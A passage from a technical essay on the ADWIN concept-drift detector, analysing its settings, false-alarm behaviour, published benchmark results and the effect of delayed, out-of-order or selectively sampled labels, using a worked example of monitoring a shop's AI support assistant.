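| Values needed before the first check | grace_period | min_num_instances | window_size_thresh | 10 |

The University of Waikato's *ADWINChangeDetector* (2020), the reference page for MOA's detector, lists δ as the only option. CapyMOA's *ADWIN*, which gives Python users access to MOA's detector, also has δ as its only numeric setting, again with a default of 0.002. MOA's chapter describes MOA's test as the Hoeffding one, but the code in both MOA and River computes the variance form.

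By default, ADWIN adds every value to its buckets but runs the tests only after every 32nd. This saves computing time but can delay an alarm by up to 31 items. In the shop's example, the tests could first cross the threshold after about 110 bad verdicts, at the 1,010th verdict overall, but the next check comes at the 1,024th, after 124 bad verdicts. The delay can be longer when verdicts arrive in daily batches of 200, because the last few in a batch may have to wait until the next day for a check.

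A tutorial from CapyMOA (2026) shows the same effect. The values in its test stream are 0 or 1 for the first 1,000 items and between 6 and 11 after that. ADWIN raises alarms at items 1,024 and 1,088, both multiples of 32, while CUSUM reacts at item 1,005. The jump is so large that most of ADWIN's delay probably comes from waiting for the next check. The second alarm most likely comes from the same jump, raised when a later check removed a few old values that the first cut had left in the window.

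Checking less often also reduces false alarms, though by much less than a factor of 32, since consecutive checks use nearly the same data. With only 200 verdicts a day, the shop could easily run a check after each one. This would detect a shift at most 31 verdicts sooner and cause somewhat more false alarms.

**Buckets of each size.** A larger M puts the bucket borders closer together, so ADWIN finds a split nearer to the true change and may cut slightly earlier. It also runs more tests, which makes false alarms a little more common because the variance form divides δ by ln n regardless of M, so the threshold doesn't rise to compensate. With M = 10, a window of 1,024 verdicts would have about 67 buckets instead of 33.

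**Minimum part length and waiting period.** In principle, lowering these two settings allows earlier alarms but also more false ones. At the defaults of 5 and 10, with δ = 0.002 and values between 0 and 1, neither setting makes ADWIN miss a cut. The correction term in the variance form already puts the threshold above 1, the most that two means can differ, for any part with five values or fewer, and no window with fewer than 52 values can reach its threshold. A waiting period of 10 is also redundant when the first check comes at item 32.

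Besides skipping parts shorter than the minimum length, the code in River and MOA subtracts the minimum length minus one from the length of each part before it computes the threshold. For 900 old and 100 new verdicts, the default minimum of 5 raises the threshold only from 0.210 to 0.215, while a minimum of 50 would raise it to 0.32. The shop might want the higher threshold as protection against one customer who gets the same wrong answer many times, but it would also delay the detection of real faults.

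A smaller δ means fewer false alarms and longer delays. The most common default is 0.002, but an R package from CEFET-RJ, a technical university in Rio de Janeiro, uses 0.00002. With that value and a check after every item, the variance form would need about 190 bad verdicts in the shop's example instead of 110. Making δ a hundred times smaller less than doubles the delay here because δ sits inside a logarithm. Anyone comparing results from two libraries should still check that both used the same value.

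MOA's chapter also mentions an optional maximum window size, which stops memory from growing without limit on a stream that never changes. Few teams will need it to limit memory, since a million values fit in about 88 buckets. A low maximum would also make ADWIN less sensitive to small changes.

### Parallel ADWIN

Even with buckets, ADWIN was too slow for some systems that handle millions of values a second. In *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* (2018), Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues measured where the original Java program spent its time. Tests for cuts took 97.8% of it, merging buckets 1.7%, and inserting new values 0.5%. That program ran its tests after every item, so the 32-item interval reduces this testing time more simply than the paper's parallel method.

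The first rewrite, intended mainly to avoid copying data in memory, kept the program's logic and was five times faster on average. The next version, Half-Cut ADWIN, was ten times faster than the original. It runs the tests in two threads that start at opposite ends of the window and meet in the middle. The fastest version, Optimistic ADWIN, was 274 times faster. One thread keeps adding new values while another tests a copy of the buckets. If the second thread finds a change, the program replaces the buckets with the shortened copy and adds the values that arrived in the meantime.

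Optimistic ADWIN relies on cuts being rare. Grulich and colleagues timed it on constant values, which never cause a cut, so the 274-fold gain doesn't account for the time it takes to replace the buckets. An alarm can also come slightly later than in Half-Cut ADWIN, because a new value may wait for the next copy, but the delay stayed below 15 microseconds. The shop receives one request about every nine seconds, so even the original program would be fast enough.

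## How often does ADWIN raise false alarms, and which changes does it miss?

ADWIN's parameter δ limits the probability of a false cut at a single time step. The shop's monitor runs one step per request, so at 10,000 requests a day, δ = 0.002 allows an average of up to 20 false cuts a day. Staff who investigate alarms need to know how many to expect in a month or a year, but on a busy stream the guarantee is too loose for them to estimate this.

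### The limit per step and the limit per run

The expected number of false cuts in a run is the sum of the probabilities at each test, even when the tests share data. The limit therefore depends on how often ADWIN runs its tests:

| Stream | Tests per day | False cuts permitted at δ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, tested after each one | 10,000 | 20 a day |
| Requests, tested after every 32nd | 312 | about 4 a week |
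| Verdicts, tested after each one | 200 | about 3 a week |
| Verdicts, tested after every 32nd | 6 | 1 in 80 days |

Testing less often delays detection only slightly on the request stream. For large jumps, *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) puts the average delay at about 23 items when ADWIN tests every 32nd item.

Other monitors have the same problem. A daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 79% chance of raising at least one in 30 days, if the results are independent. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) points out that an error rate that seems low elsewhere can be too high for monitoring, because each alarm may trigger an expensive retraining. In the simulated 30-day runs of *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares two batches of data, raised very few false alarms but also detected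 almost none of the real changes.

### False cuts on unchanging data

In 2007, Bifet and Gavaldà measured ADWIN's false cuts on streams of 100,000 random bits with a constant average. With an average of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, ADWIN made a false cut at 0.12% of the steps, about a fortieth of the 5% limit set by δ. With an average of 0.01, it made almost none.

Part of the gap comes from the cautious union bound. The correction term in the variance form explains why rare events cause even fewer false cuts. For a split with m = 100 in a window of 100,000 values, the threshold is 4.3 standard deviations of the difference between the two parts' averages when the overall average is 0.5. It rises to 7.6 when the overall average is 0.01, because the standard deviation shrinks while the correction term stays the same.

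If the ratio of one to forty also held at δ = 0.002, the shop would see a false cut about every two days if it tested after every request, and less often if it tested after every 32nd. This is a rough guess that assumes the requests are as independent as random bits.

### A slow rise after a long quiet period

In their 2007 paper, Bifet and Gavaldà also compared ADWIN with the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and three co-authors published in 2004. DDM tracks the average error rate since its last alarm and reacts when that average rises well above its lowest level. Bifet and Gavaldà kept the error rate constant, then raised it steadily over the last 1,000 items, testing four slopes. They adjusted δ so that both methods had the same false alarm rate.

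After 999,000 stable items, ADWIN detected the three steeper slopes in 77–83% of runs and DDM in 3–5%. DDM tracks the average error rate over the whole stream, and the last 1,000 items are a thousandth of it, so a sudden rise of 40 percentage points in those items would lift the average by only 0.04 points. At an error rate of 20%, DDM needs a rise of about 0.08 points. ADWIN can compare the last few hundred items with everything before them, so a long history doesn't average out a recent rise.

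DDM did better than ADWIN on the shortest streams, which had 1,000 stable items before the rise. DDM's average still moves quickly after so few items, and DDM doesn't need the stricter threshold that ADWIN uses because it tests many splits. A team that has just installed its monitor will have a similarly short history.

### A bound on estimation error

Komiyama and colleagues give a guarantee that covers a whole run. If δ is set to 1/T³ for an unchanging stream of T values, the chance of even one cut is at most 2/T, or 1 in 5,000 over 10,000 verdicts. However, such a small δ makes detection very slow.

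The √(MT) limit on ADWIN's total estimation error comes from adding up the errors after each jump. If older values were pulling the window's average far from the current rate, the older and newer parts of the window would differ enough for ADWIN to cut it. The error c values after a jump is therefore of order 1/√c, ignoring logarithms. Over a stretch of ℓ values between jumps, these errors add up to about 2√ℓ. With M such stretches in T values, the total is largest when they are equally long, which gives a limit of order M × √(T/M) = √(MT).

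This result doesn't guarantee an alarm, so a team can't use it to derive a maximum detection delay. For T = 10,000 values without any jump, the explicit limit on the expected total error is √(6T ln T) + 1, or about 744, which averages 0.074 per value. If the estimate stayed at 10% for 50 days while the true error rate was 17%, the total error could reach 700 and remain within that limit. The limit is looser for a stream with jumps.

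### Benchmarks from 2026

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) ranked detectors across many datasets. ADWIN came first at finding the true change points and was among the fastest, but it was also among those more prone to false alarms. DDM and Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly.

A high rank doesn't mean that a detector finds most changes. In *What Changed?* (2026), ADWIN with default settings had a false-alarm rate of 0.18 and missed 60% of the changes in the SEA streams, a common synthetic benchmark. An item's label in SEA depends on whether the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 10 exceeds a threshold, and each change moves the threshold. A typical move, from 8 to 9, alters the correct answer for only 8.5% of items. When the experimenters adjusted the settings until ADWIN raised no false alarms on unchanging streams, it still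 missed 60%. This suggests that the small size of the changes caused the misses, more than the choice of δ. (An anytime-valid test also had no false alarms, with delays 20% longer.)

The delays in that study ranged from 56 to 5,320 items, counting only the changes that ADWIN caught. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines delay the same way and cautions that it doesn't penalise missed changes. A detector that detects only the biggest changes can look very fast, so delays should be reported with the miss rate.

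### Few retrainings under gradual change

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations of policies for retraining a classifier. One policy retrained it whenever ADWIN found a change in its errors. Each synthetic stream had 10,000 items, with a change starting at item 5,000, and labels arrived immediately.

When the classifier also learned a little from every item, ADWIN triggered about one retraining per run. In one phase of the study, it triggered none in the 27 configurations with gradual change. These low counts are weak evidence against ADWIN, because the classifier adapted so quickly that its errors hardly rose, and no retraining policy did noticeably better than never retraining.

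The results were more serious with a frozen classifier, whose error rate rose from about 24% to about 50%. Yet under gradual change, ADWIN used only 30% of its allowed retrainings. Retraining on a fixed schedule gave higher accuracy than ADWIN, by 16 points after a gradual change and 9 points after a sudden one. Dasari concludes that ADWIN cannot detect gradual drift.

Another possible explanation is the window size of 500 that Dasari used. If that was a cap, m could never exceed 125, and the lowest possible threshold was about 0.23 in either form. The gradual change took 1,000 items, so the means of the two halves of a 500-item window differed by only about 0.065. With all 5,000 stable items still in the window, the variance form would have detected the same change about 630 items after it began. The cap would also explain why ADWIN missed sudden changes in some runs, since a jump of 0.26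 is only slightly above a threshold of 0.23.

ADWIN had the opposite problem on a set of card transactions, 3.5% of which were fraudulent. In 51 of 54 configurations, it used up its allowed retrainings before the change was supposed to happen. Dasari attributes this to volatile errors caused by the rarity of fraud. But in Bifet and Gavaldà's tests on random bits, ADWIN made the fewest false cuts when 1s were rarest, so rarity alone can't be the cause. Bursts of fraud could explain the early retrainings, as could real changes in the error rate before the official change point.

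### No alarms in 301 steps

In *AdaptLSTM*, Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) forecast the load on Alibaba's computers and used ADWIN to decide when to update the forecasting model. They tested four kinds of artificial change on each of two datasets. ADWIN raised no alarms in any of these tests, even with δ = 0.05.

Each test stream had only 301 steps. The experimenters rescaled the errors so that the normal level was 0.5 and anything above twice the normal level counted as 1. For a split in the middle of 301 values, the Hoeffding form requires a difference of 0.26 at δ = 0.05, so errors have to rise by 52%. The paper describes a rise of about 5% on the first dataset, which ADWIN would have missed at any of the usual values of δ. The short stream and the mild change are enough to explain why ADWIN raised no alarm.

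It's unclear why ADWIN missed the sudden change in the second dataset, which made the average error over the whole run four times its normal level. After rescaling, the values should have gone from about 0.5 to 1, and the Hoeffding form of ADWIN should have detected the jump about 22 steps later. One possibility is that the detector received the raw errors, which rose from about 0.03 to about 0.23, a difference below the detection threshold of 0.26. Miao and colleagues argue that detectors built for classification don't suit forecasting errors, but a fault in the set-up would explain this result at least as well.

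### Comparisons that score something else

Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods by how well a classifier performed after retraining, and didn't report alarms or delays. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. On streams that changed suddenly, decision trees scored 0.60 or 0.61 with each of the six window-based detectors. On two of the three synthetic sources, the retrained trees performed close to guessing, so even a perfect alarm might have made little difference.

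An adaptive random forest scored 0.94 on the same streams. Such a forest usually uses ADWIN to decide when to replace its trees, so the same kind of alarm can lead to a poor or an excellent result, depending on how the system responds. The near-tie between detectors is therefore very little evidence about ADWIN itself.

False alarms can even raise accuracy. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) found that detectors with more alarms usually led to higher accuracy on real streams, including the electricity prices that Khan and Sadaoui also used. Neighbouring items in these streams tend to have the same label. Frequent alarms keep restarting the classifier on the last few items, so it learns to repeat the latest label, which is often right.

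Kanneganti, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)*, used ADWIN as a baseline for their own method of separating changes that harm a model's performance from harmless changes in its inputs. In the table, precision is the share of ADWIN's reports of harmful change that were correct, and recall is the share of harmful changes that ADWIN reported.

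| Dataset | Precision | Recall | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity | 0.53 | 0.44 | 190 | 270 |
| Electricity | 0.77 | 0.69 | 85 | 125 |
| Weather | 0.57 | 0.38 | 305 | 655 |
| Poker | 0.42 | 0.39 | 430 | 485 |
| Airline | 0.56 | 0.56 | 35 | 35 |

These are poor results, but it's unclear what ADWIN was monitoring. The paper calls it an error-based method in one place and a method based on data distributions in another. If ADWIN received only inputs, it could not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The hundreds of misses also suggest that every block of data after a change counted as a miss if ADWIN raised no alarm in it. ADWIN raises its alarms around the time of a change and then uses the new level as its baseline, so a prompt alarm would be scored as one success followed by many misses.

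### Items that depend on each other

Real traffic often violates ADWIN's assumption that values are independent. Suppose again that verdicts come in groups of four identical ones, so the correct threshold is twice the one ADWIN computes. For a window of 1,000 independent verdicts with δ = 0.002, the main term of the variance form is 4.2 standard deviations, which the difference at a given split exceeds by chance about once in 38,000 times. With groups of four, the same threshold is only 2.1 true standard deviations, and the difference exceeds it by chance about once in 28 times. Because δ is 0.002 in both cases, the setting gives no sign of the increase.

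The effect can be large in experiments with other detectors. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) tested its detector with noise in which each value depended partly on the one before. Without an adjustment, the detector raised alarms constantly and could no longer detect the real change.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) found the same on real data. The researchers set the detectors' thresholds on shuffled streams, where neighbouring errors no longer resembled each other, then ran the detectors on data in its original order. On two of the streams, 68% to 99% of runs with no added change had a false alarm. Correcting for dependence between errors explained only part of this, because the real data already contained changes.

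### Mondays and nights

Cycles violate a different assumption, that the average stays constant when nothing is wrong. Suppose deliveries account for 20% of the shop's requests on most days and 30% on Mondays. With six ordinary days in the window, the variance form cuts after about 420 Monday requests, or one hour of traffic. On Tuesday the share falls back to 20% and ADWIN cuts again. The shop gets at least two alarms a week, or more than 100 a year.

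The cuts also discard history. If ADWIN drops everything before each Monday, it can never compare this month with last month, and the weekly alarms may hide a slow trend. Lowering δ would help little, because a ten-point swing over 10,000 requests is large enough to trigger an alarm at any reasonable setting.

### Remedies and what they cost

The shop can thin the stream by keeping only one item per customer or every fifth item. If four messages about a parcel always get the same verdict, keeping one loses no information. When the dependence is weaker, thinning discards useful information. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring values is 0.5 and halves with each further step. Then 15 values hold as much information about the average as five independent ones, but keeping every fifth leaves only three. Detection takes about five times as many incoming items as with independent data, while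 an ideal correction would need three times as many.

This correction replaces the ordinary variance in the threshold with the long-run variance, which includes the correlations between neighbouring values. The sensor-network study found that this works when the dependence is mild. For strong dependence, it recommends predicting each value from the previous ones and testing the prediction errors. River's ADWIN has no setting for either method, so the shop would have to write some code.

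**Aggregation.** Hourly averages smooth out bursts, but they leave ADWIN with only 24 values a day. Suppose the refusal rate jumps from 10% to 15%. With a long history of single requests, the variance form needs about 900 new requests to detect the jump, which takes just over two hours. With 900 hourly averages in the window, it needs more than six days, even though the averages hardly vary. The correction term causes most of this delay because it depends on the number of values and their possible range. If the shop rescales the averages so that 0–25% maps to 0–1, the delay falls to about 39 hours, but ADWIN can no longer distinguish between rates above 25%.

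Seven copies of ADWIN, one for each day of the week, would compare each day only with the same day in earlier weeks. Once each copy has a long history, this adds little delay to detection, because a single day brings 10,000 requests. But building that history takes seven times as long, and differences between night and day remain. Using one copy for each of the 168 hours in a week would remove those differences too, but detection would be much slower. Each copy would get about 417 requests a week and, even with ten weeks of history, would not detect the rise in refusals from 10% to 15% until the third week after it began.

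The shop could instead subtract the usual level for each hour and monitor the difference. *Real-time Drift Detection on Time-series Data* (2021) takes this approach, using a model that learns the cycles in a series that behaves differently on weekdays and weekends. The differences can be negative, so a signal between 0 and 1 now ranges from −1 to 1. Rescaling it to ADWIN's range of 0 to 1 halves every change, so the Hoeffding form needs about four times as many items to detect the same change. The usual levels also have to come from a period without faults, and they won't fit public holidays.

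The shop can replay a period it knows to be normal, in the original order, and lower δ until the number of alarms is tolerable. This accounts for dependence and cycles without modeling either, but it can make the detector useless. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* reports that setting thresholds on data in its original order eliminated the false alarms, but also almost all ability to detect the faults added for the test.

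δ is also awkward to use for this purpose because ADWIN's threshold changes so little with it. The shop would have to lower δ from 0.002 to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to double the main term of the threshold for a window of 1,000 verdicts, as the groups of four require. Detecting small changes would then take at least four times as many verdicts.

*KAISEN* (2026), which describes a system for auditing medical risk models, reports a milder trade-off with a different detector. Doubling the detector's alarm threshold cut false alarms more than fivefold, while the number of shifts detected fell only from 41 to 38 out of 48. But the average detection delay rose from about 1,800 patients to 3,400, all scored after the model had got worse.

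A replay also has to be long. If ADWIN raises no alarm in 90 days of normal traffic, and false alarms are independent, the shop can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below one a month.

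## What happens when the correct answers arrive late?

Benchmarks usually measure ADWIN's detection delay from the moment the first changed value reaches the detector. The shop's verdicts take 14 days to arrive, so its customers start getting worse answers 14 days before that moment. The total delay for them is the label latency plus the time ADWIN needs to collect enough new verdicts to cut its window.

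### Fourteen days plus 310 verdicts

Suppose an update to the model raises the assistant's error rate from 10% to 20% at midnight. For the next 14 days, every verdict that arrives is about an answer from before the update. *DT-GOL*, a 2026 study of online learning with delayed labels, calls this period the "blind adaptation zone".

When the first verdicts on the new answers arrive, ADWIN's window holds 3,000 old ones. The variance form's threshold falls to 0.10, the size of the jump, after about 310 new verdicts. At 200 a day that takes 1.6 days, so the alarm comes 15.6 days after the update. By then the assistant has answered 156,000 requests and got about 31,000 of them wrong, twice as many as it would have without the update. The Hoeffding form needs about 1,080 new verdicts and raises its alarm 19.4 days after the update.

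The shop could shorten the delay by checking more answers or by checking them sooner. Which helps more depends on the size of the jump:

| Error rate after the change | New verdicts needed | Total delay | With 400 checks a day | With verdicts after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,430 | 21.1 days | 17.6 days | 14.1 days |
| 20% | 310 | 15.6 days | 14.8 days | 8.6 days |
| 30% | 96 | 14.5 days | 14.2 days | 7.5 days |

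Doubling the number of checks saves less than a day when the error rate jumps to 20%, while halving the latency saves a week in every case. If the 14 days are mostly a backlog, the checkers could clear it once and then work on the newest answers. That would cost far less than permanently doubling the number of checkers.

A fault that lasts one day produces only 200 verdicts at the higher error rate, so ADWIN will probably miss it. If a fault lasts three days, the alarm comes more than 12 days after the fault has ended.

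The delay also hides the effect of a repair. If the shop fixes the assistant on the day of the alarm, verdicts on answers from before the repair keep arriving for another 14 days. ADWIN then needs about 440 verdicts on newer answers before it cuts again, so it confirms the improvement about 32 days after the original fault. Anyone who sees the error rate stay at 20% in the meantime might wrongly conclude that the repair failed and undo it.

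The absence of an alarm is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't cover the last two weeks of answers. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that research on drift detection has not addressed whether the evidence behind governance decisions is still sufficient after a drift.

### Experiments with delayed labels

In 2021, Gomes and colleagues showed the effect of late labels in a small experiment. They generated 100,000 items with sudden changes at items 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000. An ensemble of ten models used ADWIN to watch each model's errors and replaced a model whenever ADWIN found a change. With immediate labels, most alarms came right after the three changes, and a few came in between. With labels delayed by 10,000 items, the alarms came about 10,000 items later. The ensemble also spent longer periods below 50% accuracy, which is worse than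 guessing on a task with two equally common answers.

In that experiment, the delay was fixed and every item got a label. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, varied the delay from item to item and requested labels for only some of the items. On a stream of 4,000 items with a change halfway through, ADWIN performed well only when they requested more than 25% of the labels and the typical delay was under 200 items. Otherwise it missed the change or found it after the model had recovered by learning from new labels.

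This is partly because, with 5% of the labels, ADWIN would get only about 100 values from the 2,000 items after the change. The shop's 2% sample is a smaller share but yields 200 verdicts a day, and ADWIN's threshold depends on the number of verdicts, not their share of the traffic.

Castellani and colleagues switched to a detector that watches the inputs and needs no labels, and it found the changes promptly. But they had created most of these changes by corrupting the inputs, which favoured that detector. After an alarm, they also requested four times the usual number of labels for a short period, then half the usual number. This improved accuracy without increasing the total number of labels. The shop would gain less by doing the same after an alarm based on its verdicts, because the extra verdicts would take another 14 days to arrive.

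Models that learn from labels also perform worse when those labels arrive late. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Parreira and Prati (2026) found that measured performance fell as latency rose, across eleven datasets and seven levels of latency. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays When Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, a study of financial systems, notes that earlier work on drift detectors and scheduled retraining did not consider constraints such as labelling delay.

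### Delay relative to the length of the drift

A label delay of 14 days matters less if the drift takes a year. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, therefore divide the label delay by the length of the drift. They call a ratio of 0.25 safe, 1 the boundary and 2 unsafe. At a ratio of 2, the drift ends long before the first label for data collected during it arrives.

The experiment tested 15 classifiers on synthetic streams of 100,000 items, with label delays of 2,500, 10,000 and 20,000 items. In half of the streams the drift took 10,000 items, so the ratios of delay to drift length were 0.25, 1 and 2. In the other half the drift was instantaneous, which counts as a length of one item. Performance fell as the delay grew, but whether the drift was gradual or sudden made no clear difference. If the ratio determined the loss in performance, sudden drifts should have done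 much more damage at the shortest delay, because their ratio was 2,500 instead of 0.25. The experiment is therefore better evidence that long delays are harmful than that the ratio is the right way to measure them.

The ratio is still useful for planning. If the shop's Spanish customers arrive over 90 days, the ratio is 0.16, so the first relevant verdicts come in when about a sixth of the change has happened. For a change that takes a week, the ratio is 2.

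Awad and Sengar also let the classifiers predict again while an item was still waiting for its label. On the synthetic streams this recovered most of the loss, because the classifiers had learned from other labels in the meantime. A support assistant can rarely use this method, since the customer has usually acted on the first answer by then.

### Verdicts that arrive out of order

So far every verdict in the shop has taken exactly 14 days. Suppose instead that each takes between 0 and 28 days, with every delay equally likely. The average delay is the same, but verdicts on old and new answers now arrive mixed together, so the measured error rate rises gradually even though the true rate jumped at the update. A week after the update, a quarter of the arriving verdicts are about new answers, so the measured rate is 12.5%. It reaches 15% after two weeks and 20% after four.

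ADWIN accepts new values only at the recent end of its window. Its buckets store sums, so it can't insert a late verdict among the older ones or change a value it has already received. That leaves the shop with three options:

- **Use arrival order.** The variance form cuts about 18 days after the update.
- **Wait, then sort by request time.** If the shop holds each day's verdicts until all of them are in, the jump is sharp again, but the alarm comes after almost 30 days.
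- **Sort by request time and start again each day.** The shop keeps the individual verdicts, sorts those it has and runs a fresh copy of ADWIN over the whole list. This raises the alarm after about 9 days.

The third option is much faster because about 300 verdicts on new answers have already arrived by day 9, but in arrival order they are scattered among some 1,500 verdicts on older answers. A list of a few thousand verdicts is short enough to process again every day. But ADWIN's guarantee doesn't cover repeated runs over a list that keeps changing, so the shop would have to measure the false-alarm rate on past data.

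Sorting by request time has a more serious weakness if wrong answers get their verdicts sooner than right ones, for example because customers complain. Suppose verdicts take 5 days for wrong answers and 15 days for right ones. Among answers between 5 and 15 days old, only the wrong ones then have verdicts, so ADWIN computes an error rate of 100% at the recent end of the list. This happens every day, even when the assistant is working normally.

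Arrival order avoids this while traffic is steady, because old right answers and recent wrong ones arrive in their usual proportions, but it fails when traffic changes. If a sale doubles the number of requests and the shop still checks 2% of them, "wrong" verdicts double after 5 days and "right" verdicts only after 15. For the ten days in between, the shop receives 40 wrong and 180 right verdicts a day, an error rate of 18%. ADWIN would raise an alarm after about two days, even though the assistant is as accurate as before. Recording both dates for every verdict would let the staff recognise this pattern.

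### When complaints decide which answers get checked

The examples above assume that the shop picks the answers to check at random. Suppose it saves money by checking only the answers that customers dispute. In the table, the assistant gives 10,000 answers a day:

| Situation | Wrong answers disputed | Right answers disputed | Error rate among disputed answers | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
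| Normal | 120 of 1,000 | 81 of 9,000 | 60% | 10% |
| The shop adds a "report a problem" button | 300 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 77% | 10% |
| Errors double | 240 of 2,000 | 72 of 8,000 | 77% | 20% |
| Errors double, but nobody notices the new ones | 120 of 2,000 | 72 of 8,000 | 63% | 20% |

ADWIN can't distinguish the new button from the doubling of errors. In the last row, the assistant is wrong twice as often, but the measured rate rises by less than three points, which is too little for ADWIN to detect with 3,000 old verdicts in its window. Errors that customers don't notice may also be the most harmful, since nobody corrects them.

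If only the requests handed to a human get checked, changing the threshold for handing them over can also make ADWIN signal a change when the assistant's accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose 40% of the assistant's drafts are wrong among its 1,000 most doubtful requests a day, and 20% among the next 1,000. If the shop starts handing over both groups instead of only the first, the measured error rate falls from 40% to 30%.

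In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria measured how large this bias can get by simulating a lender whose model flags risky applicants. The lender learns the outcome for everyone it approves, but for only 10% of those flagged. The model's recall (the share of bad risks it flagged), calculated from the known outcomes, was 43 percentage points too low because the lender never learned about most of the bad risks the model had caught.

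One correction is to weight each known outcome by one divided by its chance of being checked. In the simulation, this removed nearly all the bias when the researchers used the true chances. In a variant where the chance of a check also depended on the outcome, and the weights ignored that, estimated recall was 23 points too high. The shop can avoid this bias by feeding ADWIN only verdicts from a random sample and tracking disputes separately.

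### Estimates in place of missing verdicts

Prati and de Faria also tried to estimate a model's errors while labels are pending. Their method calibrates the model's probability for each possible answer, adjusting it until predictions given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. An answer with a 70% chance of being right counts as 0.3 of an error until its label arrives, when the method replaces the estimate with the real result.

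In the lending simulation, this cut the 43-point error in recall to about one point. The correction was only partial in harder cases:

- When labels also arrived late, and later for bad risks than for good ones, the error was still 9 points.
- When every label arrived eventually but bad risks took longer, recall without any correction was almost exactly right, and the estimates made it 5.5 points too high.
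- On real card transactions with simulated delays, recall came out 14 points too low.
- On network traffic, recall was accurate, but precision (the share of flagged items that really were attacks) came out 9 points too low.

Calibration is essential when a model's scores are used in place of missing labels. In one run on the card transactions, the raw scores gave an estimated F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.95, when the true value was 0.01. Most of the transactions the model flagged had no label, so the estimate relied on the model's own confidence in those flags, which was high.

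The main difficulty for a monitor is that the calibration comes from labels that have already arrived. Just after the shop cuts its returns period, the assistant may still give 95% confidence to the answer that a customer can return shoes after three weeks, and years of verdicts support that figure. The method would keep counting each such answer as 0.05 of an error, although all of them are now wrong. Prati and de Faria note that if labels take longer to arrive than the monitor's memory lasts, the estimate consists entirely of the model's calibrated confidence. So the method can improve an estimate of accuracy while the task stays the same, but it can't give early warning of concept drift. ADWIN also couldn't use the later corrections, because it can't revise old values.

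### A depot fire that looks like a worse model

Even complete and immediate verdicts can mislead when the mix of correct answers changes. Suppose 10% of the shop's customers should file a claim for a lost parcel. The assistant gets 28% of these cases wrong, and 8% of all others. Its overall error rate is

0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 8% = 10%

After a fire at a depot, 40% of customers should file a claim. The assistant handles each kind of case as well as before, but its overall error rate is now

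0.4 × 28% + 0.6 × 8% = 16%

ADWIN raises an alarm after about 900 new verdicts, or 18.5 days after the fire. The monitored average did rise and more customers are getting wrong answers, so strictly speaking this isn't a false alarm. But the assistant itself hasn't got worse, and a team that thinks it has might roll back a harmless update.

Prati and de Faria count alarms caused by a change in the class mix as false, and measured how often they occur with DDM, which tracks the overall error rate. When the classifier was equally accurate on both classes, a change in the mix caused no extra alarms. When it got 90% of one class right and 70% of the other, the share of runs with an alarm rose by as much as 70 percentage points. ADWIN has the same weakness in principle because it also tracks only the overall rate.

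The remedy is to monitor each class separately. In the same simulations, a detector that did this raised no extra alarms when the mix of classes changed. It caught 86% of sudden 20-point drops in accuracy on the negative class, but only 53% on the positive class, which was often rare. Prati and de Faria mention that separate copies of ADWIN raised almost no alarms, so they may also have missed real changes.

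The shop would face the same shortage of data. Only 20 of its 200 daily verdicts are about lost parcels. If the error rate for those rose from 28% to 48%, a separate ADWIN for lost parcels with 300 old verdicts would need about 330 new ones to detect the change, and collecting them would take more than 16 days on top of the latency. A single ADWIN on all verdicts would do worse, because the overall error rate would rise only from 10% to 12%, too little to trigger a cut with 3,000 old verdicts.

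The "all others" group contains several classes, so its error rate can change when their proportions change. In simulations with three classes, where the classifier's mistakes on each class always picked the same wrong class, detectors that grouped the remaining classes together raised false alarms in up to 74 percentage points more runs after the class mix changed, while detectors with a separate stream for each correct answer showed no such increase.

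An approach that takes less work is to keep one ADWIN and examine the mix of cases after each alarm. The shop applies the old error rate for each kind of case to the new mix to get the overall error rate it should expect. Here that is 16%, which accounts for the whole rise. Prati and de Faria tested a more elaborate version of this on alarms from a monitor of F1. At one memory setting, it correctly identified the cause of 93% of the alarms due to a changed mix and 86% of those due to a worse classifier.

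### Changes that show before the verdicts arrive

Some changes are visible without any verdicts. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, worked out which, and Gomes and colleagues summarise the result in four cases:

| | Correct answers change | Correct answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs change** | important and observable | observable |
| **Inputs stay the same** | important but unobservable | no drift |

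The new returns policy belongs in the lower left cell, but it moves to the upper left if customers hear about it and start to ask why they have only 14 days.

Both cells in the upper row look the same until the labels arrive. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, point out that input monitors may fail to distinguish harmless shifts from real concept drift while labels lag. They suggest testing a classifier against plausible changes before deployment. Their method simulates how the data arise, weakens or strengthens one relationship step by step, and records the point at which the classifier's performance falls below an acceptable level. The shop could run a simpler test before it changes its returns period by applying the new rule to a few hundred past requests and counting how many of the assistant's answers become wrong.

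## Which numbers from a language model's traffic can ADWIN watch?

The shop has every request and answer two weeks before the first verdict, but it has to turn each exchange into a number before ADWIN can use it. Xie writes the score for exchange number t as

S_t = φ_t(X_t, F_{t−1})

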